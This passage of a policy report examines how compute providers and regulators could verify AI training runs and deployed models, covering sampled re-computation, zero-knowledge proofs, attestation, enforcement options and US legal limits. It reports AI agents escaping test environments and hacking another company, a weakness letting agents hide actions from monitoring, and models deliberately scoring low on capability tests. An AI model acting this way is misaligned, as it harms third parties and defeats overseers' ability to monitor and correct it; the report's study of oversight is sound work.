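Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 equal segments, and the developer used undeclared data in 100 of them. If the verifier repeats 22 segments chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of including at least one of the 100, using 2.2% of the original compute. Repeating the 22 segments would take about eleven weeks on 1,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. If the developer used undeclared data in only one segment, the chance of including it falls to about 2%.

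Choi and colleagues found a way to test the segments that the verifier does not repeat, using much less compute than repeating them would. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier can compare how well each checkpoint predicts a small sample of data from the preceding segment with how well it predicts text that the developer held back from training. An invented checkpoint does not show the expected improvement. With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests use 1.3% of the original compute.

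A dishonest developer might instead design a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, the developer has to derive both the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the data then changes both completely, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the dataset.

The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The memory effect also appeared in other models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. In one simulated fraud, the researchers added undeclared computer code to a single segment, equal to 5% of its data. The memory test missed this because a verifier cannot test for data it has not been told about. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, so the verifier knew which segment to repeat, and repeating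 it exposed the change.

A more careful developer could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. The method could therefore support a rule on how much data or compute a developer used, or catch a developer that misreported a large share of its sources, but it is weak evidence that a developer avoided a small collection of dangerous biology papers. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot specify the data in advance.

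As tested, the method requires the developer to give the verifier its data, code and weights, which developers want to avoid. Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and keep disconnected from outside networks. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the files into the cluster, where software checks them against the hashes, runs the tests, and reports only whether the developer passed. The code and data still have to leave the developer's machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this a major downside, since governments might one day consider such code as sensitive as the location of their nuclear weapons.

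### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof works without a trusted chip maker or a trusted cluster. The developer first publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then runs a calculation, such as a test, and produces a mathematical proof that those weights give the stated result. A developer that used other weights would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the result.

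Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far more computation than the work it covers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. Even at that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the small GPT-2 run would take more than six months, so nobody will prove a frontier training run this way for the foreseeable future.

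Running a finished model takes much less computation than training one, but proving that computation is still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and reported that proving one inference took 388 seconds. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites 803 seconds for each pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days.

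Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving out the training and proving only the finished model's score on text chosen by an auditor. The developer has to commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it cannot adjust the model to do well on that text. The model can score a text in one pass, without generating any. For a text of 512 tokens, proofs took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, a test of 500 such texts would take about 18 hours. These times cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would take longer.

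This approach has disadvantages that the protected environment avoids. The developer sees the auditor's texts and can train on them before the next test, so the auditor needs new ones each time. The developer must also reveal the model's architecture, which leading companies often keep secret. Scoring a given text is also a limited safety test. It can show that a model assigns a high probability to a particular refusal, but seeing what the model would write requires generating the text, which takes one pass per token.

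Other methods need less computation or handle larger models. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds, then opens a small sample of them for checking. Sampling makes it fast, but the method reveals the few weights that the sample involves. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while proofs stay the same size and take the same time to check. That helps the verifier, but the developer still has to produce the proof.

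For now, attestation is more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for large models because it adds a few percent of overhead rather than hours or days of computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) also describes attested hardware as the efficient alternative to "prohibitive" zero-knowledge proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth the extra computation mainly between parties that cannot agree on any chip maker to trust, such as rival governments.

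### Checking a deployed model by its answers

A developer could pass a safety test with one model and serve another. If the developer does not serve the model from a protected environment, a verifier with a trusted copy of the approved model can check the answers for signs that the model was switched.

Sending the approved copy the same question and comparing the answers is not a reliable check, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that sent a large model the same question 1,000 times, on settings that should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer.

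In one method, the service reveals the random seed it used to choose its tokens. The verifier feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and checks, at each position, whether that copy would have chosen the same token with the same seed. Honest services matched on more than 98% of tokens, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a service that had compressed its model to 4-bit numbers to save money. The service needs no extra computation, and the verifier can check an answer several times faster than the model wrote it.

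The main results are for models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Small changes to the larger model's settings were harder to detect when the service and the verifier used different chips. The verifier needs a copy of the model's weights, which a frontier developer would not hand over, although a protected environment could hold it. The verifier also needs the questions that go with the answers. Using real users' questions intrudes on their privacy, but if the verifier writes its own, a dishonest service might recognise them and use the approved model only for those.

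*One Token Is Enough* (2026) studies a way to check which model a service is running without access to the model's weights. The verifier asks the service trivial everyday questions many times and records how often it gives each one-word answer. These frequencies form a fingerprint of the model, which could reveal that the service had replaced an expensive model with a cheap one. The check is less likely to catch a developer that made a small change to the approved model, since most of the model's answers to these questions would stay the same.

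### How the protection blinds the provider

Confidential computing lets a customer prove facts about its work while hiding everything else. Once the customer turns it on, the provider can no longer read the customer's files, even under a court order.

The provider also loses some usage data, because protected mode turns off the chips' performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual tools for timing and tracing work on the chip stopped functioning. A provider that counted operations with those counters would have to go back to estimating utilisation. It would still have its order records, hours and power readings. Energy use was the same or slightly lower with protection on, so classifiers that use measurements from a power cable should still work, although the published tests of them do not appear to include protected workloads.

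A provider can learn about a workload through attestation only if the customer cooperates. The hardware will sign the measurement (a hash) of any program, including a secret one. If a developer writes its own training software and shows the provider a valid attestation of it, the provider learns only an unfamiliar hash. To learn more, the provider must first agree with the customer on a program that checks the workload, and the customer must then run it.

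Customers have good reasons to turn on the encryption but few to volunteer an attestation. Anthropic is developing confidential inference to protect its users' data and its own model weights, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* announces a research programme to protect weights and other sensitive data. If encryption spreads without attestations, regulators will see less than they do now. A law could avoid this by requiring certain attestations from customers who rent very large amounts of compute.

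Providers could still enforce some rules without attestation. Microsoft, for example, relied on its own business records and a press report when it acted against the Israeli ministry, and encrypted memory would not have affected either source.

### What an attestation leaves open

Published physical attacks weaken the assurance from attestation when the adversary is the party that holds the machine.

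Even perfect hardware cannot prove that a developer ran only the workloads it attested to. Suppose the developer from the earlier example rents 60,000 chips and attests to several small, lawful runs that used 25,000 of them. Even if every attestation is true, the developer may be training a secret model on the other 35,000. The provider's bill would reveal the gap because it covers all 60,000 chips. A regulator that wants a complete account therefore needs both the attestations and the bill, and should ask the developer to explain any large difference between the compute it rented and the compute it attested to.

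This comparison covers only the chips that the regulator knows about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a partial remedy: checking that every publicly available model comes from a verified training run. This check would miss models that developers keep secret. Shavit would go further by having chips record hashes of the weights in their memory at random times, and having inspectors visit a sample of chips to read the hashes. He estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Existing chips do not keep such records, so manufacturers would have to change their built-in software.

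An attestation can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of prompts, but it cannot show that the prompts were hard enough or relevant to the danger. Some models can deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills, and the hardware would sign those low scores too. Developers also usually add instructions, filters, and tools such as web search to the models they serve, and any of these can make the product safer or more dangerous than the weights alone. The score covers these additions only if the auditor includes them in the software that the hardware measures.

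## Acting on a violation, and who acts when the provider is the developer

A compute provider that suspects a violation can do anything from sending an email to ending the contract. Heim and colleagues mention a range of responses but don't say how much evidence each would need. This matters because usage data rarely proves a violation, and wrongly stopping a customer can cost that customer millions of dollars within days.

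### From a question to a closed account

The table gives suggested grounds for each response. The responses run roughly from mildest to strongest, although a provider can report a customer to the authorities at any point.

| Response | Trigger | Evidence needed | Feasible today? | Harm if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Usage does not match the declaration | A classifier's flag or an unusual order | Yes | Staff time and some confidential information |
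| Withhold new capacity until the customer shows approval | An order is large enough to cross a threshold | The order itself | Yes | A delayed project |
| Slow or pause a workload | The explanation fails, or usage passes the approved amount | Usage data that ties particular chips to the run | Yes for chosen machines, rarely for a chosen model | Lost compute, and lost service if the model has users |
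| Close the account | A confirmed violation, a refused licence or a sanctions listing | A completed review or an official decision | Yes, routinely | All the customer's work with that provider stops |
| Report to the authorities | Reasonable grounds to suspect a violation | Records that an investigator can check | Yes, if an agency is ready to receive the report | An innocent firm faces an investigation |

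A provider can reasonably question a customer whose activity a classifier has flagged, even if most flags are wrong, because answering is fairly little trouble for an innocent customer. But the question also warns a guilty one. American banks have this problem when they report suspicious transactions, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. A developer that had secretly trained a large model could copy the weights once it was warned. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. A provider with strong evidence should therefore contact the regulator before it contacts the customer.

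If a provider stops a workload on 10,000 chips for a day, and the customer rents each chip for $2.50 an hour, the customer loses 10,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $600,000 of compute. The developer in the running example rents 60,000 chips, so it would lose $3.6 million. It can usually resume the training run later from a saved checkpoint. If the provider gives no warning, the developer also loses the work done since its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints on 10,000 chips, that is at most $25,000 of compute.

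The provider can also slow a run by capping the power of the chips or the speed of the network between them. In a training run, slowing a few machines slows all the others. Running at half speed for a day delays the customer half as much as stopping for a day, and it gives both sides time to settle the question before the run finishes.

Withholding capacity prevents a violation instead of interrupting one, and the November 2026 export rule takes the same approach to licences. The main drawback is delay. If the provider keeps 60,000 chips idle for a customer whose paperwork is late, someone loses $3.6 million a day in rent. A developer can avoid this by filing a notice early. But if the law requires approval, the delay depends on how fast officials work, so they would need a deadline too.

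Heim and colleagues also suggest pausing a run that uses more compute than its approval allows, but the provider has to estimate the compute used. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and the provider assumes that the 60,000 chips run at 34% utilisation. It would pause the run after about 57 days. If utilisation is actually 45%, the run will have passed the limit on day 43. If it is 25%, the run will have used only about three-quarters of its allowance when it is paused. A provider should therefore use its estimate to decide when to ask for better measurements as the limit approaches, and should pause the run only if the customer refuses to supply them.

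Using mild responses first can save innocent customers money. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 workloads, a classifier wrongly flagged 49 customers and an inquiry cleared 44 of them. If each had 10,000 chips, pausing all 49 for a day based on the flag alone would waste $29.4 million of their compute, compared with $3 million if only the five not cleared by the inquiry were paused.

These figures leave out the harm to users. When a provider stops 10,000 chips that serve a popular model, the customer loses the same $600,000 of compute, but everyone who relies on the model also loses access to it. Some of these users will be businesses that have built products on the model, and none of the users has broken a rule. A provider can't estimate this harm from its usage data, because the number of requests doesn't show whether people are writing poems or handling emergency calls. Unless the model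 is causing serious harm, it makes more sense to refuse the developer extra capacity and set a date for withdrawing the model than to stop the chips at once.

### Acting against a single model

Heim and colleagues rate account-level enforcement as "highly feasible". Providers control their hardware physically and through management software, and they already revoke customers' access. Heim and colleagues consider model-level enforcement currently impossible unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data.

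Suppose a developer serves five models from 10,000 chips and a regulator withdraws its approval of one. The provider can see which machines are busy but not which model each is running. It can tell the developer to stop serving that model and trust the developer to comply, or it can switch off all five. Splitting the models between separate accounts would help the provider switch off just one, but only if the developer kept each model in its assigned account.

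Attestation could allow a narrower response. Heim and colleagues mention that a provider might automatically refuse to run software for an unapproved model. The hash check that links a served model to its safety test could enforce this if the protected hardware compared the hash with a list. A list of banned models would be easy to evade, since changing one weight changes the hash. A list of approved models would work better but would have to include every update. The provider would also have to prevent the customer from loading models outside the protected environment.

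A provider may be able to act without identifying the model if the danger shows up in network traffic. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, which would contact many outside machines. The provider could cut the cluster's outside connection while leaving the chips running. Disconnecting the cluster would barely disturb an ordinary training run, but it would shut down a public service.

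A provider that sees only the volume and destination of traffic would not always detect a violation. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, a 2026 Associated Press report, says they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. A login with stolen credentials can look like ordinary traffic to such a provider.

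### What Microsoft's action achieved

A provider can act on part of an account, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. After the Guardian reported on the unit, Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that the law firm Covington & Burling would review Microsoft's business records, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

Microsoft closed only part of the ministry's account. Smith wrote that it had disabled specified subscriptions and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A subscription is a unit of billing and access, so Microsoft could switch off particular ones without knowing what each file contained. Disabling only some subscriptions limits the harm of a mistake, but it could also have stopped lawful work stored under the same subscription.

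The review took more than five weeks, which gave the unit time to move its data. The unit appears to have moved the surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to a Guardian extract published by the business and human rights resource centre BHRRC. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the account is right, the unit kept its recordings after Microsoft stopped providing the service.

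A developer midway through a frontier training run would find it much harder to switch providers. It can copy its checkpoints quickly, but it then needs tens of thousands of linked chips elsewhere, and few providers have that many free. Moving a finished model is easier, because the developer can spread it across several smaller providers. A provider therefore has more influence when it pauses a training run than when it cuts off a model already in use, unless other providers cut the model off too.

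Microsoft did not need a regulator's permission because it was enforcing its own terms of service. "We decide what products and services to offer to our customers," Smith wrote. Heim and colleagues encourage providers to add safety conditions to their terms, which would let them act before any legislature does. But a customer can choose a provider with looser terms. A provider can also apply its terms unevenly, and a customer that disagrees may have to sue while its machines stand idle.

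### Rules, authority and appeal

Heim and colleagues write that before compute providers could enforce public rules, a US scheme would still need formal rules on when a developer can use compute at a given scale, formal channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between government and industry. They add that the scheme should include a process for appeal and corrective action.

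With rules on access, a developer would know in advance what could make it lose its chips. Heim and colleagues suggest basing these rules on developer licences and on risk assessments done before training and deployment, with closer oversight of developers that have behaved riskily before. A provider could then check whether the required documents exist instead of assessing the model's safety itself, which it is poorly placed to do.

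A provider that receives an urgent order to stop 60,000 chips needs a formal channel to confirm that the order is genuine. Someone could forge an order to cost a competitor millions of dollars. The provider also needs to know whom to contact at weekends, and whether the agency's reply permits or requires it to act.

The division of authority could depend on how long the response lasts. For example, the law might let a provider pause a workload for 48 hours on its own judgement, then require it to restart the machines unless a regulator confirms the pause. A mistaken pause would cost a customer with 10,000 chips up to $1.2 million. If the regulator took two weeks to hear an appeal, the loss would grow to $8.4 million, or about $50 million for a customer with 60,000 chips. Ordinary litigation takes far longer, so an appeal would help only if someone could decide it within days or restore access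 in the meantime. The law would also have to settle who pays for a mistaken pause, because few providers would pause a large customer on suspicion without some protection from lawsuits.

Penalties can push providers towards the opposite mistake, refusing legitimate customers. Most US export controls impose liability whether or not the company intended a violation, according to a guide for data center operators published by Mondaq (2026) and written before the November export rule. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice its value, whichever is greater. Renting out 1,000 chips for a year at $2.50 an hour brings in about $22 million, so a penalty of twice the rent would be about $44 million. Refusing a doubtful customer costs much less if another is waiting for the chips. A safety scheme that punished providers only for serving customers they should have refused would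 therefore lead them to turn away some legitimate ones, who would need a way to challenge the refusal.

The US government also lacks some of the powers it would have to delegate. Heim and colleagues point out that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act might support action against foreign users of American compute, but it requires a continuing national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from domestic companies, but that does not include the power to stop a run. Heim and colleagues think new legislation will probably be needed, and suggest giving the job to an office within the Commerce Department.

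### California's shutdown requirement

California nearly created one of these powers in 2024. *SB 1047*, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a "covered model", roughly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train such a model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

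The duty covered American customers as well as foreign ones, unlike the federal proposal of the same year. It required operators to have a switch but didn't settle when they should use it. The bill let the Attorney General sue, which would have pressured operators to install the switch. An operator deciding whether to stop a suspicious run would still have had little guidance, and a customer whose run was stopped by mistake would have had to seek a remedy outside the bill.

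Like the 2023 executive order, the bill also set its threshold too high to catch every cluster that can train such a model. According to a California Senate analysis, it covered only clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as the order. The operator of 60,000 H100s could have argued that it had no duties under the bill, because their peak is about 5.9 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the peak is about 1.2 × 10^20, and the same cluster would qualify. The words "theoretical maximum" favour the higher figure, but lawmakers could avoid the argument by specifying the number format.

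### When the provider would be checking itself

A duty to screen prospective customers does little when a company trains models on its own machines, as Google and Meta do. Even if the rules cover internal use, the people who check its AI lab work for the same company, which profits from the lab's models.

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when they are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress. They cite OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon as examples of close partners. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, though its concern was competition.

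An independent provider can have a similar incentive. A customer that rents 60,000 chips at $2.50 an hour pays $1.3 billion a year, and the provider may lose that contract if it reports the customer. The provider has the opposite incentive when the customer is a rival developer. If SpaceX paused Anthropic's rented chips, the delay could help SpaceXAI. A company in this position might be too lenient with its own lab and too strict with competitors. Outside inspection would address the leniency, but preventing unfair treatment of rivals requires letting someone else decide whether to pause their chips.

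One of several remedies Heim and colleagues propose is a chip registry that would record every sale and transfer of advanced AI chips. An inspector who knew that a company had bought 200,000 chips could then ask to see all of them. The registry would be most useful for detecting hidden clusters, but it would not reveal what a company was doing with a cluster it had declared. Google also uses AI chips that it designs itself, so the registry would need production figures from the factories that make them.

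Spot checks could test what the company says about its declared clusters. Inspectors would need measurements from outside the company's control, because staff who run the machines can also edit the logs. An electricity supplier's meter could provide some, but in a large data center it may measure the combined power use of training, public AI services and ordinary web hosting. If inspectors visit a random tenth of the sites each quarter, a 90-day training run has only about a one-in-ten chance of being visited while it is under way. To check the other runs, inspectors would need records that the company could not secretly change afterward.

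A licence for compute providers would give regulators a way to punish false reports. Governments already license operators of critical infrastructure in other industries. But withdrawing Google's licence to run its data centers would cut off millions of cloud customers, and officials would hesitate to do that over a reporting violation. Heim and colleagues also suggest making access to advanced AI chips conditional on compliance. Refusing the next shipment would slow a provider's growth without switching anything off, so the threat is more believable. This would have less effect on a company that designs its own chips, unless the factory that makes them also had to refuse its orders.

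Whistleblowers can report things inspectors are unlikely to find, such as an instruction to describe one large run as several small ones. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers and their contractors from blocking staff reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against staff who made them. The protection would have applied when employees had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking specified requirements or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

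A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 suggests that this protection might be too narrow. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for alleged breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, California's provision protected disclosures to public officials, so it probably would not have covered a conversation with a private evaluator. A scheme that relies on outside evaluators would need rules on what employees may tell them.

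Separating the firms would do most to remove the incentive, but it would also have the greatest drawbacks. Heim and colleagues want providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers, if necessary by using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. They point to industries that restrict how a platform's owner may compete on it. If Google had to sell its data centers, Google DeepMind would become an ordinary customer, but Google would lose the benefits of designing its chips, data centers and models together. The new owner would also depend heavily on DeepMind's rent. A registry combined with frequent outside inspections therefore looks like a better first step, with separation reserved for companies that file false reports.

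### The pauses and pledges of 2026

OpenAI enforced limits on itself in September 2026, when it stopped training its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty setting and got some access to the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

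A developer can therefore stop its own work at short notice and bear the cost. At $2.50 per chip per hour, leaving 60,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $40 million, although the developer can use the chips for other work during the pause. The developer also knows which model to stop, whereas a compute provider would have had to shut down machines without knowing which ones were running it.

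But OpenAI decided both when to stop training and when the repairs were good enough to resume. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed, more than three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, the day before, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, had published the results of an earlier pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that after the July incident OpenAI's employees also decided how quickly to resume training and testing the same models.

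OpenAI's compute providers would have noticed the pause if a large cluster had gone idle. A pause in reinforcement learning would have been harder to recognise if OpenAI had used the same chips to serve the public, since both involve a lot of similar computation. For a useful check, OpenAI would need to name the clusters it had paused. The providers could then compare its statement with their power and network records.

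Other promises would put outsiders inside the companies. In September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Evaluators with this access can see far more than a compute provider can, including the kind of evidence needed to judge whether a model is safe.

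OpenAI still controls part of what reaches the public. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six in the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

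Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator raises a question about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Like a compute provider with one very large customer, Accenture could lose other revenue if it delivers an unwelcome report.

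Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made a broader but voluntary promise on 29 September, when they signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Some signatories train on their own machines, so an auditor could examine labs that no outside compute provider can check. But the companies choose their auditors, and the pledge does not give auditors the power to stop a training run.

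Outside auditors would also struggle to produce a finding clear enough to justify closing an account. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results may reveal little about a model outside the settings of the test. Auditors could more easily show that a developer skipped a required test or misdescribed a training run, since those are facts about the company's conduct.

These arrangements provide more access than the remedies that Heim and colleagues proposed, but much less compulsion. An evaluator who reads training records can learn things that no chip count would reveal. However, an embedded evaluator's access depends on the company's consent, whereas a registry or licence would still apply to a company that stopped cooperating. The two approaches could support each other. For example, if OpenAI showed an evaluator only "selected" models, a list of the company's chips and their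 hours of use would reveal how much computing remained unexplained.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, tried to compel OpenAI through the courts, suing it on 16 November 2026, the day it signed the evaluator agreements. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claims that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that the July attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

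California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state is challenging. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, or eight hours' rent for 10,000 chips. A court could count violations differently, but the penalties are likely to matter less than the requested order, which would require monitoring systems and secure test environments.

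The suit came four months after the attack, so this route is too slow to stop a dangerous run. But it gives OpenAI a hearing, a decision by someone with no stake in the cloud market, and a right of appeal, all of which the provider-based scheme still lacks. If the state wins, the judge will need a way to tell whether OpenAI obeys the order. A compute provider could help without reading any code, because its network records would show whether a supposedly isolated test cluster had exchanged data with the outside world.

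## Legal limits on access to customers' data, at home and abroad

In a lawsuit such as California's, a judge can ask for particular records about one company. A law that made compute providers collect records on all their largest customers, or look inside their workloads, would face constitutional challenges in the United States. It could also conflict with other countries' laws when the customer or the chips are abroad.

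In *Compute Monitoring*, an article written at Stanford Law School, Lu (2025) concludes that the government can probably require providers to report who a customer is and how much compute it used, but that requiring them to open encrypted data or build tools for doing so would probably be unconstitutional.

### When a provider's check counts as a government search

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict companies acting for themselves. A provider that reads a customer's files to protect its own business can pass on what it finds. If it reads them mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the search must meet the same standard as a police search. Lu therefore starts with the provider's reasons for looking.

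The Supreme Court has not given a clear test for when a private company's search makes it a government agent, and lower courts use several. The closest precedents involve child sexual abuse material, which online services must report if they find it but do not have to look for. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for such material, because no law required it to scan. In another case, a court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had its own business purpose for monitoring.

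By this reasoning, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been safe, since providers had to report only the training runs they knew about. A law that required them to look for such runs would be harder to evade, but it would weaken their claim to be acting on their own behalf. To support that claim, providers could cite their acceptable-use policies, which already forbid some harmful activity. But Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train, so inspections that began when a law took effect would appear to be done for the government.

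Automated checks create a further problem, because without a warrant officials may not search further than the company already has. Two appeals courts have ruled that officers went too far when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others allowed such searches, one because Google's matching was reliable enough that the officer learned nothing new. A workload classifier could not meet that standard, because only 28% of its flags were right in the earlier illustration, and an official who opened the customer's code would learn far more than the flag revealed. A flag might still help to justify a warrant.

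The government's best argument for mandatory checks on customers comes from banking law. If a statute orders the checks, the provider's motives matter less, and a court will mostly ask whether the checks are reasonable. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping duties, and two years later it held that customers had no protected expectation of privacy in their bank's records. But in 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to contest a demand before facing a penalty. A law on compute would have to give providers a chance to contest demands before they are penalized.

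### Billing records and content

A search occurs when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that the customer actually holds and that courts consider reasonable. Courts use "privacy" here for a company's papers as well as for personal information. A customer that encrypts its data clearly expects privacy, but courts have not settled whether that expectation is reasonable for data in the cloud.

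Lu compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase, which courts have long respected. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, since police who lawfully hold a letter may have it translated. Others reply that a translator works from public knowledge, whereas nobody can guess an encryption key. Lu also relies on two later Supreme Court decisions that require police to get a warrant, one before searching a phone and the other before collecting long-term location records from a phone company. In both, the Court considered how much phones reveal about people's lives.

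This part of the argument fits a phone user better than an AI developer. A frontier developer is a company that picks its supplier and negotiates its contract, and the Supreme Court said in 1950 that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. Lu concedes that training data may look less personal than browsing history but adds that it often includes health or financial information. Still, the Fourth Amendment does protect companies' papers, and a court could protect encrypted code as a locked-up business secret without deciding that renting chips is like carrying a phone.

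The government can also invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, and distinguished these from the conversation. Lower courts have extended it to internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu classes compute purchases and usage logs with dialled numbers, and encrypted files with the conversation.

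The legal status of power and network readings is less clear, because they are not content but a classifier uses them to infer what the customer is doing. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house to detect lamps for growing cannabis. In 2018 an appeals court held that a city searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, though it found the search reasonable. Both rulings depended heavily on the special protection the law gives homes. A provider measures its own equipment in its own building, so a developer would probably lose a similar challenge. The developer's chances would improve if classifiers became good enough to identify datasets or model designs.

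A customer can also consent to a search, perhaps by accepting the provider's terms of service. Some courts have held that users who agreed to such terms gave up their protection. Others have found that giving the provider a general right of access does not allow the police to search the files. The leading providers' terms leave customers in control of their data and include no notice of monitoring for law enforcement, so Lu doubts that they amount to consent. A provider could add an explicit clause, which a frontier developer's lawyers would certainly read. But if the law required every provider to include that clause, a developer could argue that it had no choice but to accept it.

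### Decryption and compelled speech

Providers can also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The government can usually require a business to disclose undisputed facts that are easy to provide, if the disclosure serves a substantial public interest. A requirement to report a run's dates and amount of compute should meet this standard. A requirement to report whether a model could help with malicious hacking might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion about something it cannot see. The 2024 proposal included such a test of capabilities but did not explain who would apply it.

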